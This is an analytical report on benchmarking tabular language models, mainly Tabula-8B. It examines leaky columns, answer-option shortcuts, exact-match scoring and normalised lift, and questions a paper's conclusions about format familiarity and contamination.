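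One of their own results suggests that T4 wasn't necessary. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3-8B on general instructions and some quartile questions, with no T4 data, and it scored 94.2% on the Peloton table. It may still have recalled the weekdays rather than calculated them, because the web pages Llama 3 was originally trained on surely include many dates with their weekdays. A better test would use dates for which nobody has records, such as 30 November 2387, because the arithmetic is no harder but the model would have little to recall.

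Gorla and Puduppully contrast calendar arithmetic with memorization, which suggests that a model deserves more credit for calculating the weekday than for remembering it. The calculation is reasoning in the ordinary sense, since it takes several steps and works for dates the model has never seen. But it uses only the date column, and the answer would be the same in any table with that date. Gorla and Puduppully recommend excluding tasks that don't require reasoning over several features, and that standard would exclude the Peloton table whether the model calculated the weekday or remembered it.

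### Titles that state the subject

The task is to sort online courses sold by Udemy into four subjects. A hypothetical course called "Guitar Basics for Beginners" is obviously about music, so its price and number of subscribers add nothing.

This is a reading task that a language model can do without training on tables. With the same prompts, Llama 3-8B scored 70.6%. Gorla and Puduppully trained a copy, called Alpaca, on about 50,000 general instruction examples that included no tables. It scored 94.2%, achieving more than nine-tenths of Tabula-8B's improvement over the baseline. Tabula-8B's remaining five-point lead could come from practice with the prompt format, from memory or from the other columns, and the scores don't show which.

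Gorla and Puduppully describe the Udemy task as "likely a text classification task". Yet when they recalculate their averages, they include it among the datasets with documented contamination, although they report no Udemy rows in T4. Contamination and course titles that name the subject need different remedies, because removing copies of the table from the training data would leave those titles unchanged.

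Text doesn't always make a task easy, though. On a table of financial sentences labelled by sentiment, where the task is almost entirely reading the sentence, Tabula-8B scored 64.1% against a baseline of 54.2%, while Alpaca scored 69.4%. Training on tables evidently did not make Tabula-8B a better reader in general, so its near-perfect Udemy score more likely reflects how plainly the titles reveal the target.

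Mráz and colleagues tried to keep such tasks out of their benchmark by requiring useful information in both the text and the other columns. One of their tables, for example, lists job advertisements, some of them fraudulent. TabPFN, the neural network trained on artificial tables, identified the fraudulent ones with 85.2% accuracy from the other columns alone and 96.2% when the text was included. The text helps a great deal, but the other columns are also useful.

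### Answers planted in text

A revealing text column is harder to find than a revealing number because the same information can be worded in many ways. To show this, Mráz and colleagues hid the answer in an extra text column and measured how well TabPFN could use it. They drew 100 rows from each of several yes/no datasets. They first added the target itself as a feature, which gave the expected 100% accuracy, and then disguised the target.

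TabPFN works with numbers, so the text had to be encoded first. The table compares three encodings by average accuracy over four datasets. TF-IDF counts the words in each entry and gives rare words more weight. FastText represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, and averages the lists over the entry. The third encoding uses a small relative of BERT, a language model that takes account of how the words fit together.

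| How the answer was disguised | Example | TF-IDF (%) | FastText (%) | BERT variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms that did not occur in the training rows | "great" for "good" | 76.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The word "positive" or "negative" among random words | "apple mountain positive girl" | 100.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| The same word among words of opposite sentiment | "favourable positive sad charming" | 100.0 | 78.6 | 84.9 |

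Each encoding missed the answer in at least one form. TF-IDF doesn't represent the similarity in meaning between "great" and "good", so it treats an unseen synonym as an unknown word, and the 76.1% presumably comes mostly from the ordinary columns. Averaging hurts FastText because irrelevant words dilute the one that reveals the answer. Words of opposite sentiment cause errors in both encodings that represent meaning, while TF-IDF depends only on whether "positive" is present.

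The exact percentages deserve little weight because individual scores move in steps of about five points, which implies only about 20 test rows per dataset. With so few rows, FastText's 88.7% means about two mistakes per dataset. Mráz and colleagues also acknowledge that real leaks are rarely this artificial.

Still, the experiment shows that a benchmark maker who checked a text column with TF-IDF could conclude that it was safe even though a language model could read the answer from it. Mráz and colleagues did not test models such as Tabula-8B that take in the whole row as text, so it is unknown how well those models would have recovered the target from each disguised version.

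### Columns computed from later data

All the shortcuts so far are visible in the row to someone who knows what to look for. A column can also mislead because of how someone computed it. This often happens with relational databases, which spread information over several linked tables. A shop might keep customers in one table and orders in another. To make predictions about customers with a single-table method, someone has to summarise the orders as new columns, such as the number of purchases in the past month.

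In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent the training data and existing columns, and asked it in a single prompt which columns were useless and what new ones to add. For two tasks about how people respond to event invitations, the agent wrote columns called sql_hist_ignore_rate and sql_hist_repeat_rate. Each summarised other people's known answers over a week.

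The trouble was the choice of week. Suppose the prediction is for a Wednesday, and by Tuesday night 20 of 100 people had ignored their invitations. A legitimate column would say 20%. If the column covers the whole week, it also includes people whose answers became known between Thursday and Sunday. Should 180 out of 400 people have ignored their invitations by then, the column would say 45%. It leaves out the person whose behaviour the model has to predict, but it still shows that invitations were about to become less popular, which nobody could have known on Wednesday. (The figures are invented.)

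Such a row looks normal because the "hist" in the column names suggests history and 45% is a believable rate. Xu and colleagues found the fault by reading the record of the agent's work and asking the agent to check itself. They excluded both columns from their results. The agent's other additions raised the average score over 12 tasks from 0.760 to 0.784, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

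They do not report the scores with the two faulty columns included, so it is unclear how much the leak would have helped. Xu and colleagues had already omitted the same database from their main comparison because earlier work had raised concerns about leakage. An agent that can write dozens of columns in a few minutes makes this kind of mistake easier to introduce, and someone still has to read the queries to catch it.

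### Telling a revealing column from background knowledge

A model that knows high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes should be better at predicting diabetes, and that should not count as cheating. But it is hard to distinguish using this kind of knowledge from reading the answer in a column that reveals it.

A workable rule is that a column reveals the target if someone who knows the subject could give the right answer nearly every time from that column alone. If they would want to see the rest of the row, their knowledge is useful background. A doctor who saw only a blood-sugar reading would usually want to know more about the patient, but hours worked, a workout date or a course title would each be enough to give the answer.

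The rule has limits. Row numbers in the labour-force table reveal the answer only to someone who knows how the file is sorted, so "the subject" has to include the file. Subtracting one income from the other requires two columns. The weekly invitation rate would pass because it only makes an answer more or less likely, even though it uses information from the future. Catching that column requires separately asking whether its value would have been available when the prediction was made.

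A harder test is to choose a Pokémon's main type out of 18. One row describes Sharpedo, with a second type of Dark, an attack score of 120 and a speed of 95. Someone who knows the games can answer Water from the name alone. Someone who has never played might guess Water because the name resembles "shark", but would treat that as a hint and want more evidence.

Language models appear to be closer to the experienced player. Llama 3-8B scored 67.7% on this table without further training, against a baseline of 14.0%, and battle statistics alone probably can't explain that gap. Tabula-8B reached 99.0%, and its training collection included the answers for all 98 Pokémon that Alpaca got wrong. Gorla and Puduppully did not test any model on the names alone, which would have settled the matter. The name should count as a revealing column for these models on the available evidence. A reference to a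 shark in the name would be a fair clue for newly invented Pokémon, whose types no model could have memorized.

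## What the answer options and the scoring give away

The options in a quartile task are ordered ranges with printed cut points, and each range holds about a quarter of the rows. Gorla and Puduppully suggest that this order and balance, together with numeric leakage, may make quartile tasks artificially easy. The cut points and the order do make the task easier, but balance only makes the lift look better. Exact-match scoring makes the task harder for a model that has never been trained to give this kind of answer.

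### Cut points and order

The answer options for Bitcoin's closing price show that prices run into the thousands and that half the days in the table closed below about 7,698 dollars. They also make it possible to answer by copying a price from the row. Without the options, a person answering the question would have to come up with a number.

The cut points even contain information from the future. The Bitcoin table covers 2014 to 2023, and the printed prompts use the same ranges for dates years apart. The top quarter in the prompt for 27 May 2019 therefore starts at 20,297 dollars, although Bitcoin did not close above 20,000 dollars until December 2020. This would count as leakage in a forecasting test, though it would hardly help a model choose the range for that day.

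A model doesn't need a precise figure to pick the correct range. Any estimate from 13% below the true price that day to 130% above it would be marked correct. Inaccurate calculations can also earn credit in ordinary multiple-choice tests. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models solved the same problems with and without answer options. When a model's calculation was far off, it often reached the same wrong value with the options and then chose the nearest one. Even after a correction for guessing, scores were 12 to 27 points higher with options. In a quartile task, the model doesn't have to look for the nearest option, because the ranges cover every possible number.

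Rough estimates are useful because the ranges are ordered. If the task is to name a Pokémon's type, no wrong answer is closer than another. But suppose a model always misjudges a row's position among the sorted values by ten percentiles, half the time too high and half the time too low. It picks the wrong range only when a cut point lies in between, which happens on 10% of all rows for each of the three cut points. It is therefore right 70% of the time. For any error *e* of up to a quarter of the table,

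accuracy = 1 − 3*e*

With an error of about 15 percentiles, such a model would score 54.3%, the same as Tabula-8B on the exam table. A score well above the baseline can therefore reflect a real but modest ability to tell high values from low ones.

Ordered answer options do not help a model that has no other basis for a prediction. On a table of used cars, Tabula-8B scored 26.2% against a baseline of 25.0%. Gorla and Puduppully suggest that language models exploit the order using an ability to compare numbers acquired before any training on tables, but did not test this.

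### Balance

Equal ranges don't help a model find the right answer. They only lower the baseline from which lift is measured.

In Gorla and Puduppully's results, the most common quartile range holds from 25% to 38% of the test rows, although they write that each range holds 25% by definition. Ties probably cause the imbalance, because no cut point can separate rows that have the same value.

This matters for the five quartile tasks on which Tabula-8B had no positive lift, because three of them have baselines above 33%. On a table about Amazon shopping habits, the model scored 28.6%, below the 33.1% baseline. It scored only 26.2% on the used-car task, but that was slightly above the task's baseline.

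### Exact matching

Llama 3-8B, the base model for Tabula-8B, scored below 25% on at least 40 of the 46 quartile tasks. On three of them, including tables of Netflix and Tesla share prices, its score rounds to 0.0%. Most of its answers on those three must have had the wrong form, perhaps a bare price or only part of a range. Even without any data on share prices, a model that always named the same valid range would be right about a quarter of the time, and a model that named valid ranges could be wrong on every row only by systematically avoiding the correct one. Gorla and Puduppully do not print these answers or say how strictly they matched the text to the options.

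The problem also occurs with named categories. On a table of weather records, Llama 3-8B scored 0.1%, although always giving the most common answer would have scored 43.8%. Alpaca, the copy of Llama 3-8B trained on general instructions without tables, scored 60.4%. So when Tabula-8B beats its base model, part of the gap may come from practice at writing answers in the required form.

Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring how likely the model finds the text of each option. The most likely option counts as the answer, so no answer can have the wrong form. Wang and colleagues' original UniPredict model worked in a similar way. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares this method with tests in which a model picks a lettered option. Which method suits a model better depends on the task, and solved examples reduce the difference without removing it.

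### Why lift is not comparable across tasks

The largest possible lift is 100% minus the baseline. A perfect model gains 74 points when the baseline is 26%, but only 5.1 on the stroke table, where the baseline is 94.9%. An average of lifts therefore gives much more weight to success on balanced tasks.

Normalised lift corrects for this by dividing by the room available:

normalised lift = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

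It equals the number of the baseline's mistakes that the model avoids, minus any new mistakes the model makes, divided by the baseline's total mistakes. The table shows it for five of Gorla and Puduppully's Tabula-8B results. In the "legendary" task, the model predicts whether a Pokémon belongs to a small group of rare ones.

| Task | Baseline (%) | Accuracy (%) | Lift (points) | Largest possible lift (points) | Normalised lift |
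|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin closing price | 26.3 | 99.1 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 0.99 |
| Exam results | 26.6 | 54.3 | 27.7 | 73.4 | 0.38 |
| Pokémon, legendary or not | 91.3 | 98.1 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 0.78 |
| Spam email | 87.1 | 90.5 | 3.4 | 12.9 | 0.26 |
| Stroke | 94.9 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.00 |

Tabula-8B's raw lift was about eleven times as high on Bitcoin as on the legendary task, and four times as high on the exam results as on the legendary task. After normalisation, Bitcoin is modestly ahead of the legendary task, and the exam results are far behind both.

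A high normalised lift doesn't show how the model found the answers. Llama 3-8B scored 96.4% on the legendary task without further training, a normalised lift of 0.59, but Gorla and Puduppully list both Pokémon tables among those with documented contamination.

Normalising the lift narrows the gap between types of task but doesn't remove it. The median normalised lift, calculated from Gorla and Puduppully's scores for each dataset, is about 0.44 for quartile tasks and 0.06 for binary tasks, so the ratio between the medians falls from 13 to about 7. Leaving out the eleven price tables only lowers the quartile median to just under 0.4. Normalising can't make a negative lift positive, so the cases where Tabula-8B fails to beat a constant answer are still concentrated outside the quartile tasks.

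Gorla and Puduppully could reply that they also report Cohen's kappa, which can reach 1 on any table with at least two classes. Kappa is never lower than normalised lift, because *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is a weighted average of the class shares and so can't exceed the largest share, which is the baseline. When all four ranges are equally common, *p*ₑ is 0.25 whatever the model predicts, and the two measures are equal. On lopsided tables, kappa is usually higher. For the legendary task, kappa must lie between 0.87 and 0.89, however the model's mistakes are divided between the two answers.

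Kappa therefore confirms part of the contrast between task types and weakens the rest. Of the 12 datasets where it is negative, six are binary, five are categorical and one is a quartile task. But 30 binary datasets had no positive lift, and on 24 of them agreement was at least as good as chance. Gorla and Puduppully plot kappa by task type but print only the average over all 165 datasets, 0.336. Printing the median for each type would show how much of the contrast is due to the choice of measure.

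### Answering from the options alone

In some tests, the options alone can give away the answer. Researchers have studied this mostly in multiple-choice exams, where each question has its own options and the right one may stand out. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, mention models that lean towards an odd number when the other options are even. The usual check is to hide the question and see whether a model still beats chance.

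Models often beat chance when they see only the answer options, but researchers disagree about what this means for their scores when they also see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) investigated this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* with a contrast set of 820 questions. The questions come in pairs with the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", and each option is right for one question in the pair, so a model that ignores the question can do no better than chance. They ranked 12 models on the contrast set and on the 7,611 questions it came from, and the rankings barely differed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten.

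Balepur and Rudinger conclude that shortcuts in the options did not explain these models' high ranks. The options may still have helped, because the rankings would have stayed the same if all 12 models had gained about the same amount from them.

Newer models that reason at length before answering gain a lot from seeing the answer options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered without any. Nearly every model still did better with options after Raman and colleagues raised the scores without options to account for random guessing. Choosing the option closest to a calculated answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with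 options and wrong without them.

Some of the gap may come from grading, because a program marked the free answers and may have rejected correct ones. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which compares the two formats on questions about videos, acknowledges a similar problem. A system that identifies the right event but describes it in unexpected words can lose credit, so the comparison overstates the benefit of answer options by an unknown amount.

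In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models only the answer options, without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% of school science questions right. Letting models reason first significantly improved their options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. The written reasoning was sometimes shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 for being the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Among the science answers that relied on guessing the question, the guess matched the original for 83% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones.

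Balepur and colleagues argue that it isn't always a flaw when a model answers correctly from the options alone, because someone who can reconstruct a science question from its options and then answer it presumably knows some science. Their evidence depends on the models' written reasoning, which passed three standard checks but may differ from how the models reach their answers.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to 12 benchmarks. It counted a question as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options alone while guessing a different question from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this criterion reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. Removing the questions with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

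Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may leave many that another model can. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) removed questions from Ukrainian judges' exams that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5% under the same conditions. Ovcharov tested other models, but not GPT-5.6, for recall of published questions and found no sign that memory explained their success.

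Models that are better at using the options don't necessarily depend on them more. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the options of several questions about the same text, so that eliminating a question's own wrong options was no longer enough to find the answer. On a reading test, the strongest model lost 3 points and two of the weaker ones lost 24. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which covers 12 models on medical questions, withholding the options widened the gap between smaller and larger models from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Raman and colleagues found the reverse, with larger gains for larger models, but they allowed models to reason at length, while Eltahir and colleagues asked for direct answers.

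The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the reassuring results mostly concern rankings. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), for example, six chatbots scored higher with answer options but ranked in the same order without them. Options could still change how Tabula-8B ranks against XGBoost, because only Tabula-8B can read them.

### Options plus one column

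An options-only test would reveal no problem with the Bitcoin task. Without the rows and the solved examples, all the prompts would be identical, so a model that always picks its most probable answer would give the same one every time. It would score about 25%, whichever range it chose and however capable it was. Adding solved examples from other days wouldn't change this, since they don't identify the day in question.

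Ovcharov found a close parallel in a set of Swiss law exams, where the answer options are phrases such as "i and iii" that refer to numbered statements in the question. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance. Answer options that give a price range are similar, because nobody can judge whether "between 7697.92 and 20297.03" is right without a number from the row.

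Balance also prevents a false alarm that Ovcharov had to correct for. On the filtered judges' exam, Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time when it wasn't shown the question. A was the right answer to 29% of the questions, so the model scored 29.2%, which could be mistaken for evidence that it was using clues in the options. In a quartile task with equal ranges, favoring one option can't score more than 25%.

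A chance-level result would therefore not rule out the shortcut through Adj Close, which requires both the cut points from the options and a number from the row. To test for this kind of shortcut, researchers would keep the template and the options, delete all but one feature from both the row and the solved examples, and repeat the test for each column. On the Bitcoin table, Adj Close alone should be enough to score about 99%. On the exam table, a model that really combines the marks should score lower with a single mark than with the full row. Gorla and Puduppully did not run this test.

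For numeric columns, the one-column rule gives much the same information without using a model. Testing the model also catches course titles, names and workout dates, but the result needs interpretation. If Tabula-8B could pick Bitcoin's price range from the date alone, it would presumably be using memorized prices, since a date doesn't resemble a price.

Balepur and Rudinger point out that a model that can answer a multiple-choice item without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it has it. Similarly, a model that succeeds with Adj Close alone may still use other columns when they are available. A test that one model fails may also be easy for a stronger one, as GPT-5.6 showed on the judges' exam, so a newer model could still find the answer in a column that Tabula-8B can't use by itself.

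## Learning the answer format versus learning about tables

Llama 3-8B does badly on quartile tasks, and Tabula-8B, the same model after further training on tables, does much better. That training could have taught the model to draw inferences from columns, or it could mostly have taught it what form an answer must take, which is called format familiarity.

To separate learning the answer format from learning about tables, Gorla and Puduppully trained other copies of Llama 3-8B on material with few or no tables and gave them the same test questions. The results show that much of Tabula-8B's improvement doesn't require training on millions of tables. They are weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that such training adds further improvement only on share and cryptocurrency prices.

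### Four models with one starting point

The first control model, Alpaca, was trained on general instructions paired with model answers. The instructions include giving three tips for staying healthy and explaining why 4/16 is equivalent to 1/4. The second, Alpaca+Q, was trained on the same instructions plus 10,000 quartile questions. These questions came from 20 of the 46 quartile tables and were written in the format used for Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully then removed those 20 tables from the quartile comparison, leaving 26.

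| Model | Further training after Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | none |
| Alpaca | 50,000 general instructions |
| Alpaca+Q | the same instructions and 10,000 quartile questions from 20 tables |
| Tabula-8B | roughly 24 million table rows |

All four models received the same rows and the same four solved examples, and all used greedy decoding, but the text around the rows and examples differed. Tabula-8B's prompts used its special tokens. Alpaca's prompts followed the layout of its training data, with a general instruction to predict the correct value, the numbered examples and the new row, and a heading for the answer.

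Gorla and Puduppully treat Alpaca and Tabula-8B as parallel versions of one model to measure what the tables contributed, but the two also differ in the length and method of their training. Alpaca went through its data once in batches of 128, or about 390 updates. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Gardner and colleagues trained Tabula-8B for 40,000 updates and let every weight change. A model trained on general text for as long as Tabula-8B might score higher or lower than Alpaca, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tables exactly.

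### Yes/no and named-category tasks

On the 119 binary and categorical tables, Alpaca scored between the other two models.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean lift (points) | Tables with no positive lift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 47.7 | −9.4 | 75.6 |
| Alpaca | 58.6 | 1.6 | 60.5 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5 | 6.5 | 50.4 |

Before rounding, Tabula-8B scores 15.9 points higher than Llama 3-8B, and Alpaca scores 10.9 points higher than Llama 3-8B. Gorla and Puduppully therefore attribute 69% of Tabula-8B's improvement (10.9 ÷ 15.9) to general instruction training and the remaining 31% to training on tables.

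Those shares depend on the starting point. Llama 3-8B was 9.4 points worse than a constant answer that ignores the row, so most of Alpaca's 10.9-point gain only closed that gap. Alpaca beat the constant answer by 1.6 points and Tabula-8B beat it by 6.5, so by this measure instruction training accounts for about a quarter of the total. The 69% figure is a fair description of how Llama 3-8B improved, but it is weak evidence of which model uses the features better.

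According to the paper's abstract, Alpaca "recovers 92.2%" of Tabula-8B's accuracy on these tasks. This figure is even less informative, because always giving the same answer averages 57.0% accuracy, which is already 90% of Tabula-8B's.

The medians support Gorla and Puduppully better. Alpaca's median lift was −0.7 points on binary tables and −1.8 on categorical ones, while Tabula-8B's was 2.5 and −0.3. Alpaca matched or beat Tabula-8B on 38.7% of the 119 tables. On a typical binary or categorical table, neither model was much better than a constant answer, so there was little visible benefit from training on tables to explain.

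Tabula-8B's higher mean comes from a minority of tables. Gorla and Puduppully list only five of the 119 datasets as contaminated, and just two of those, on Peloton workouts and women's employment, are among the ten with the largest gaps between Tabula-8B and Alpaca. The other eight include tables of company employees, Indian cricket matches and German fintech companies. Their scores therefore don't support their claim that eight of the ten datasets contributing most to the gap show contamination. The claim seems to refer to Tabula-8B's ten highest scores, five of which are on quartile tasks. When they exclude the five contaminated datasets, the gap in mean lift only falls from 4.9 points to 4.1.

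Other studies give mixed evidence on instruction training. Gorla and Puduppully cite a paper on GTL, another tabular language model. In that paper, a base model ranked cases no better than chance (about 0.50, where 1 is perfect), while instruction-trained models from a different family scored 0.58 to 0.63 without GTL's table training. The comparison is weak because the models differ in family as well as training, but it points in the same direction as the Alpaca result.

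Gardner and colleagues' results were less favorable to instruction training. On part of their test collection, two commercial instruction-trained models, Claude Instant and Claude 3 Sonnet, barely improved as the number of examples grew. Beyond three examples, they did worse on average than every other method. The researchers suggest that learning to follow instructions may weaken a model's ability to learn from examples. But if they used exact matching here too, it may also have lowered these models' scores.

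The choice of base model may matter more than the choice of table data. According to the Hugging Face page for the model *mistral-v0.3-tablellm*, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on each of four collections of table instructions and found that the base model affected the results more than the collection did. All the trained models were trained on tables, though, so this comparison doesn't show what table data adds to general instructions.

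### Quartile tasks and the 71.3%

Quartile tasks are the more important test because Tabula-8B did much better on them. These are the mean lifts on the 26 remaining tables.

| Model | Mean lift (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | −16.7 |
| Alpaca | 5.6 |
| Alpaca+Q | 25.8 |
| Tabula-8B | 34.0 |

The baseline on these tables averages about 27%, so Llama 3-8B was right on only about 11% of rows. The accuracy of a model that sometimes writes an invalid answer is

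accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

If Llama 3-8B's valid answers were at least as accurate as random guesses, at most about 42% of its answers were valid (10.6 ÷ 25). On the three tables where its score rounds to 0.0%, the valid share must have been far lower.

Gardner and colleagues had already noticed this kind of failure. In their tests, Llama 3-8B scored below random guessing with no solved examples and much higher with just one. They suggested that the model needs a few examples to learn the form of the task, though four were evidently not enough on quartile tasks.

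Gorla and Puduppully measure the contribution of format familiarity by asking how much of Alpaca's deficit disappears when it also trains on quartile questions:

share of gap closed = (Alpaca+Q − Alpaca) ÷ (Tabula-8B − Alpaca) = (25.8 − 5.6) ÷ (34.0 − 5.6) = 20.2 ÷ 28.4

This comes to 71.1% with the rounded figures and 71.3% with the unrounded ones. The remaining gap is 8.2 points, which Gorla and Puduppully break down by subject.

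| Quartile tables | Number | Alpaca+Q mean lift | Tabula-8B mean lift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock or financial | 12 | 48.2 | 66.1 | 17.9 |
| Other | 14 | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| All | 26 | 25.8 | 34.0 | 8.2 |

Tabula-8B had no advantage on the 14 other tables, so they conclude that format training "fully recovers" its performance once the risk of contamination is controlled. They attribute the 17.9-point advantage on financial tables to contamination because they found rows from several price tables in Tabula-8B's training collection.

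Memory could explain those 17.9 points, but so could Tabula-8B's far greater practice with ranges. If a tenth of its training rows had numeric targets, it saw about 2.4 million questions of this kind, compared with Alpaca+Q's 10,000. It could be better at finding the column that nearly repeats the target and matching it to a range.

### Was it only the format?

The 71.3% measures format familiarity only if Alpaca+Q learned only the format from its extra questions. But those questions came from real tables and included the correct answers, so Alpaca+Q had also trained on tabular data, though on far less of it than Tabula-8B. ratishsp's *TLM Illusion*, the download page for the two control models, describes the questions as "quartile (binned-regression) tabular examples".

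Alpaca+Q could also have learned from some of the 20 tables to copy a nearby number, the shortcut that makes price tasks easy. One table contains share prices for the games company Roblox, and Tabula-8B scored 96.9% on it. In the data-science salary table, a second salary column probably repeats the target for most rows. If the 10,000 questions were spread evenly, Alpaca+Q saw about 500 from each table. A model can do well on questions like these by copying, so training on them rewards copying as well as writing a valid range. A third table concerns gold prices. Tabula-8B scored 74.2% on it, which is too low to suggest that another column repeats the target exactly, but high enough that the other columns may closely predict it.

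Going by the scores for each dataset, about three-quarters of Alpaca+Q's total improvement over Alpaca came from ten of the 26 test tables. These ten contain share or cryptocurrency prices, and copying works on them. On these tables, Alpaca averaged 37% accuracy, Alpaca+Q 76% and Tabula-8B 99%. If learning to write a range were all that mattered, one might expect gains on every quartile table, because the answers are worded the same way in all of them.

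This pattern doesn't prove that Alpaca+Q learned copying from the extra questions. Llama 3-8B may already have been able to match a number to a range, and practice with the answer format may only have helped it use that ability. In that case, the gains would still be largest on price tables, where matching is enough. On a table whose features barely predict the target, even perfect familiarity with the format can't raise accuracy much above 25%.

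The Peloton table somewhat supports this more favorable reading. Alpaca+Q scored 94.2% on it without any T4 data, while Llama 3-8B scored 0.6% and Alpaca scored 21.2%, the same as always naming the most common weekday. Training on the quartile questions therefore had a large effect, even though the answers here are weekdays, not ranges. The names of the 20 training tables don't suggest that they teach weekdays, so the training must have helped the model use something it already knew or could calculate.

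However, this also means Alpaca+Q learned more than how to word a quartile answer. It may have learned to look for the relevant column, or to follow the pattern in the solved examples. Whether this counts as format familiarity or a basic skill with tables depends partly on how those terms are defined. Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge in a footnote that learning a format is hard to separate from genuine understanding.

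The extra questions also didn't help on every table. On a table about Pakistani academics, where the answers were named categories, Alpaca scored 28.1% and Alpaca+Q scored only 2.4%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 65.0%.

### An insurance table on both sides

Alpaca+Q, the control meant to rule out contamination, also probably had some contamination of its own, which gave it an unfair advantage on at least one test table. Four of its 20 training tables are about health-insurance charges and are almost certainly copies of the same data. XGBoost's scores on two of them are identical in Gardner and colleagues' results, at 25.8% with four rows and 70.8% with 32. A fifth insurance table stayed in the test set, and its name and similar scores suggest it is another version. Alpaca scored 32.4% on this table, Tabula-8B 65.9% and Alpaca+Q 83.4%.

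The insurance table also appears to be among the 12 "stock or financial" datasets. Gorla and Puduppully don't list that group, but its average lift is 66.1 points. Given the lifts of the ten price tables, the other two tables' lifts must add up to about 70 points to produce that average. Every pair that does so includes the insurance table. Judging by the scores, the other table in the pair appears to be a table of 5,000 films.

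The comparison holds when the tables are regrouped. If the first group contains only the ten price tables, Tabula-8B leads by about 23 points in that group. On the other 16 tables, the average lifts are about 10.0 for Tabula-8B and 10.9 for Alpaca+Q, or 8.0 and 7.8 without the insurance table. The two models therefore tie outside price data on the tables compared, but the choice of tables matters a great deal.

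### The 20 missing tables

Gorla and Puduppully were right not to test Alpaca+Q on the 20 tables it had trained on. But this also excluded most of the tables that Tabula-8B did well on and that contain no market prices.

The removed tables include Roblox shares and gold prices, but 18 others have nothing to do with financial markets. The next comparison was calculated for this report from Gorla and Puduppully's scores for individual datasets and is not a result they report.

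| Quartile tables | Number | Tabula-8B mean lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used to train Alpaca+Q, not market prices | 18 | about 35 |
| Kept for testing, in the paper's "other" group | 14 | 6.5 |

The extracted text of the score table is garbled in places, including the baseline for the anime table, one of the 18. The other 17 tables average 34.3 points. Any plausible baseline for the anime table, from 25% to 34%, puts the average for all 18 at about 35 points.

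The published averages provide a separate check. Tabula-8B's mean lift was 35.6 points on all 46 quartile tables and 34.0 on the 26 that remained. The mean for the 20 removed tables must therefore be

(46 × 35.6 − 26 × 34.0) ÷ 20 = 37.7 points

Taking out Roblox (71.9 points) and gold (47.7) leaves about 35 again.

Plain Alpaca's average lift on the 18 removed tables was only about 8 points, so Tabula-8B's advantage over it was about 27 points there, compared with about 4 on the 14 remaining tables. The evidence that Tabula-8B's advantage "exists only on stock datasets" comes from a set that excludes most of the other tables where it had an advantage.

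Some examples show how large the missing advantages were.

| Removed table | Baseline (%) | Alpaca (%) | Tabula-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 30.3 | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Life expectancy by country | 26.6 | 35.3 | 75.6 |
| Football players | 27.3 | 29.0 | 67.8 |
| House sales in Ames, Iowa | 27.1 | 29.1 | 58.2 |
| Exercise and fitness | 28.0 | 29.9 | 57.7 |

Many of the 14 remaining tables may contain little information about their targets. Gardner and colleagues report XGBoost scores with 32 labelled rows for eight of them, and six of those scores are between 24% and 31%, close to chance. XGBoost usually scored between 48% and 90% on the removed tables for which they report such a score. If no method can predict a table's target, two language models will tie on that table no matter how much their abilities differ.

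The paper says that the 20 training tables were chosen at random. By a rough calculation, a random choice would split the tables without market prices this unevenly less than once in a thousand draws. It would also include about five of the 11 share and cryptocurrency tables on average, but the training set includes only Roblox. The paper doesn't discuss the imbalance. Whatever the cause, the tables left for testing are not representative of the 46.

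### How much this changes

Tabula-8B's results on the removed tables do not prove that it learned to reason about tables. Alpaca+Q might also have done well on them if it had trained on other tables instead. Plain Alpaca's low scores don't rule this out, because Alpaca had no practice with quartile answers.

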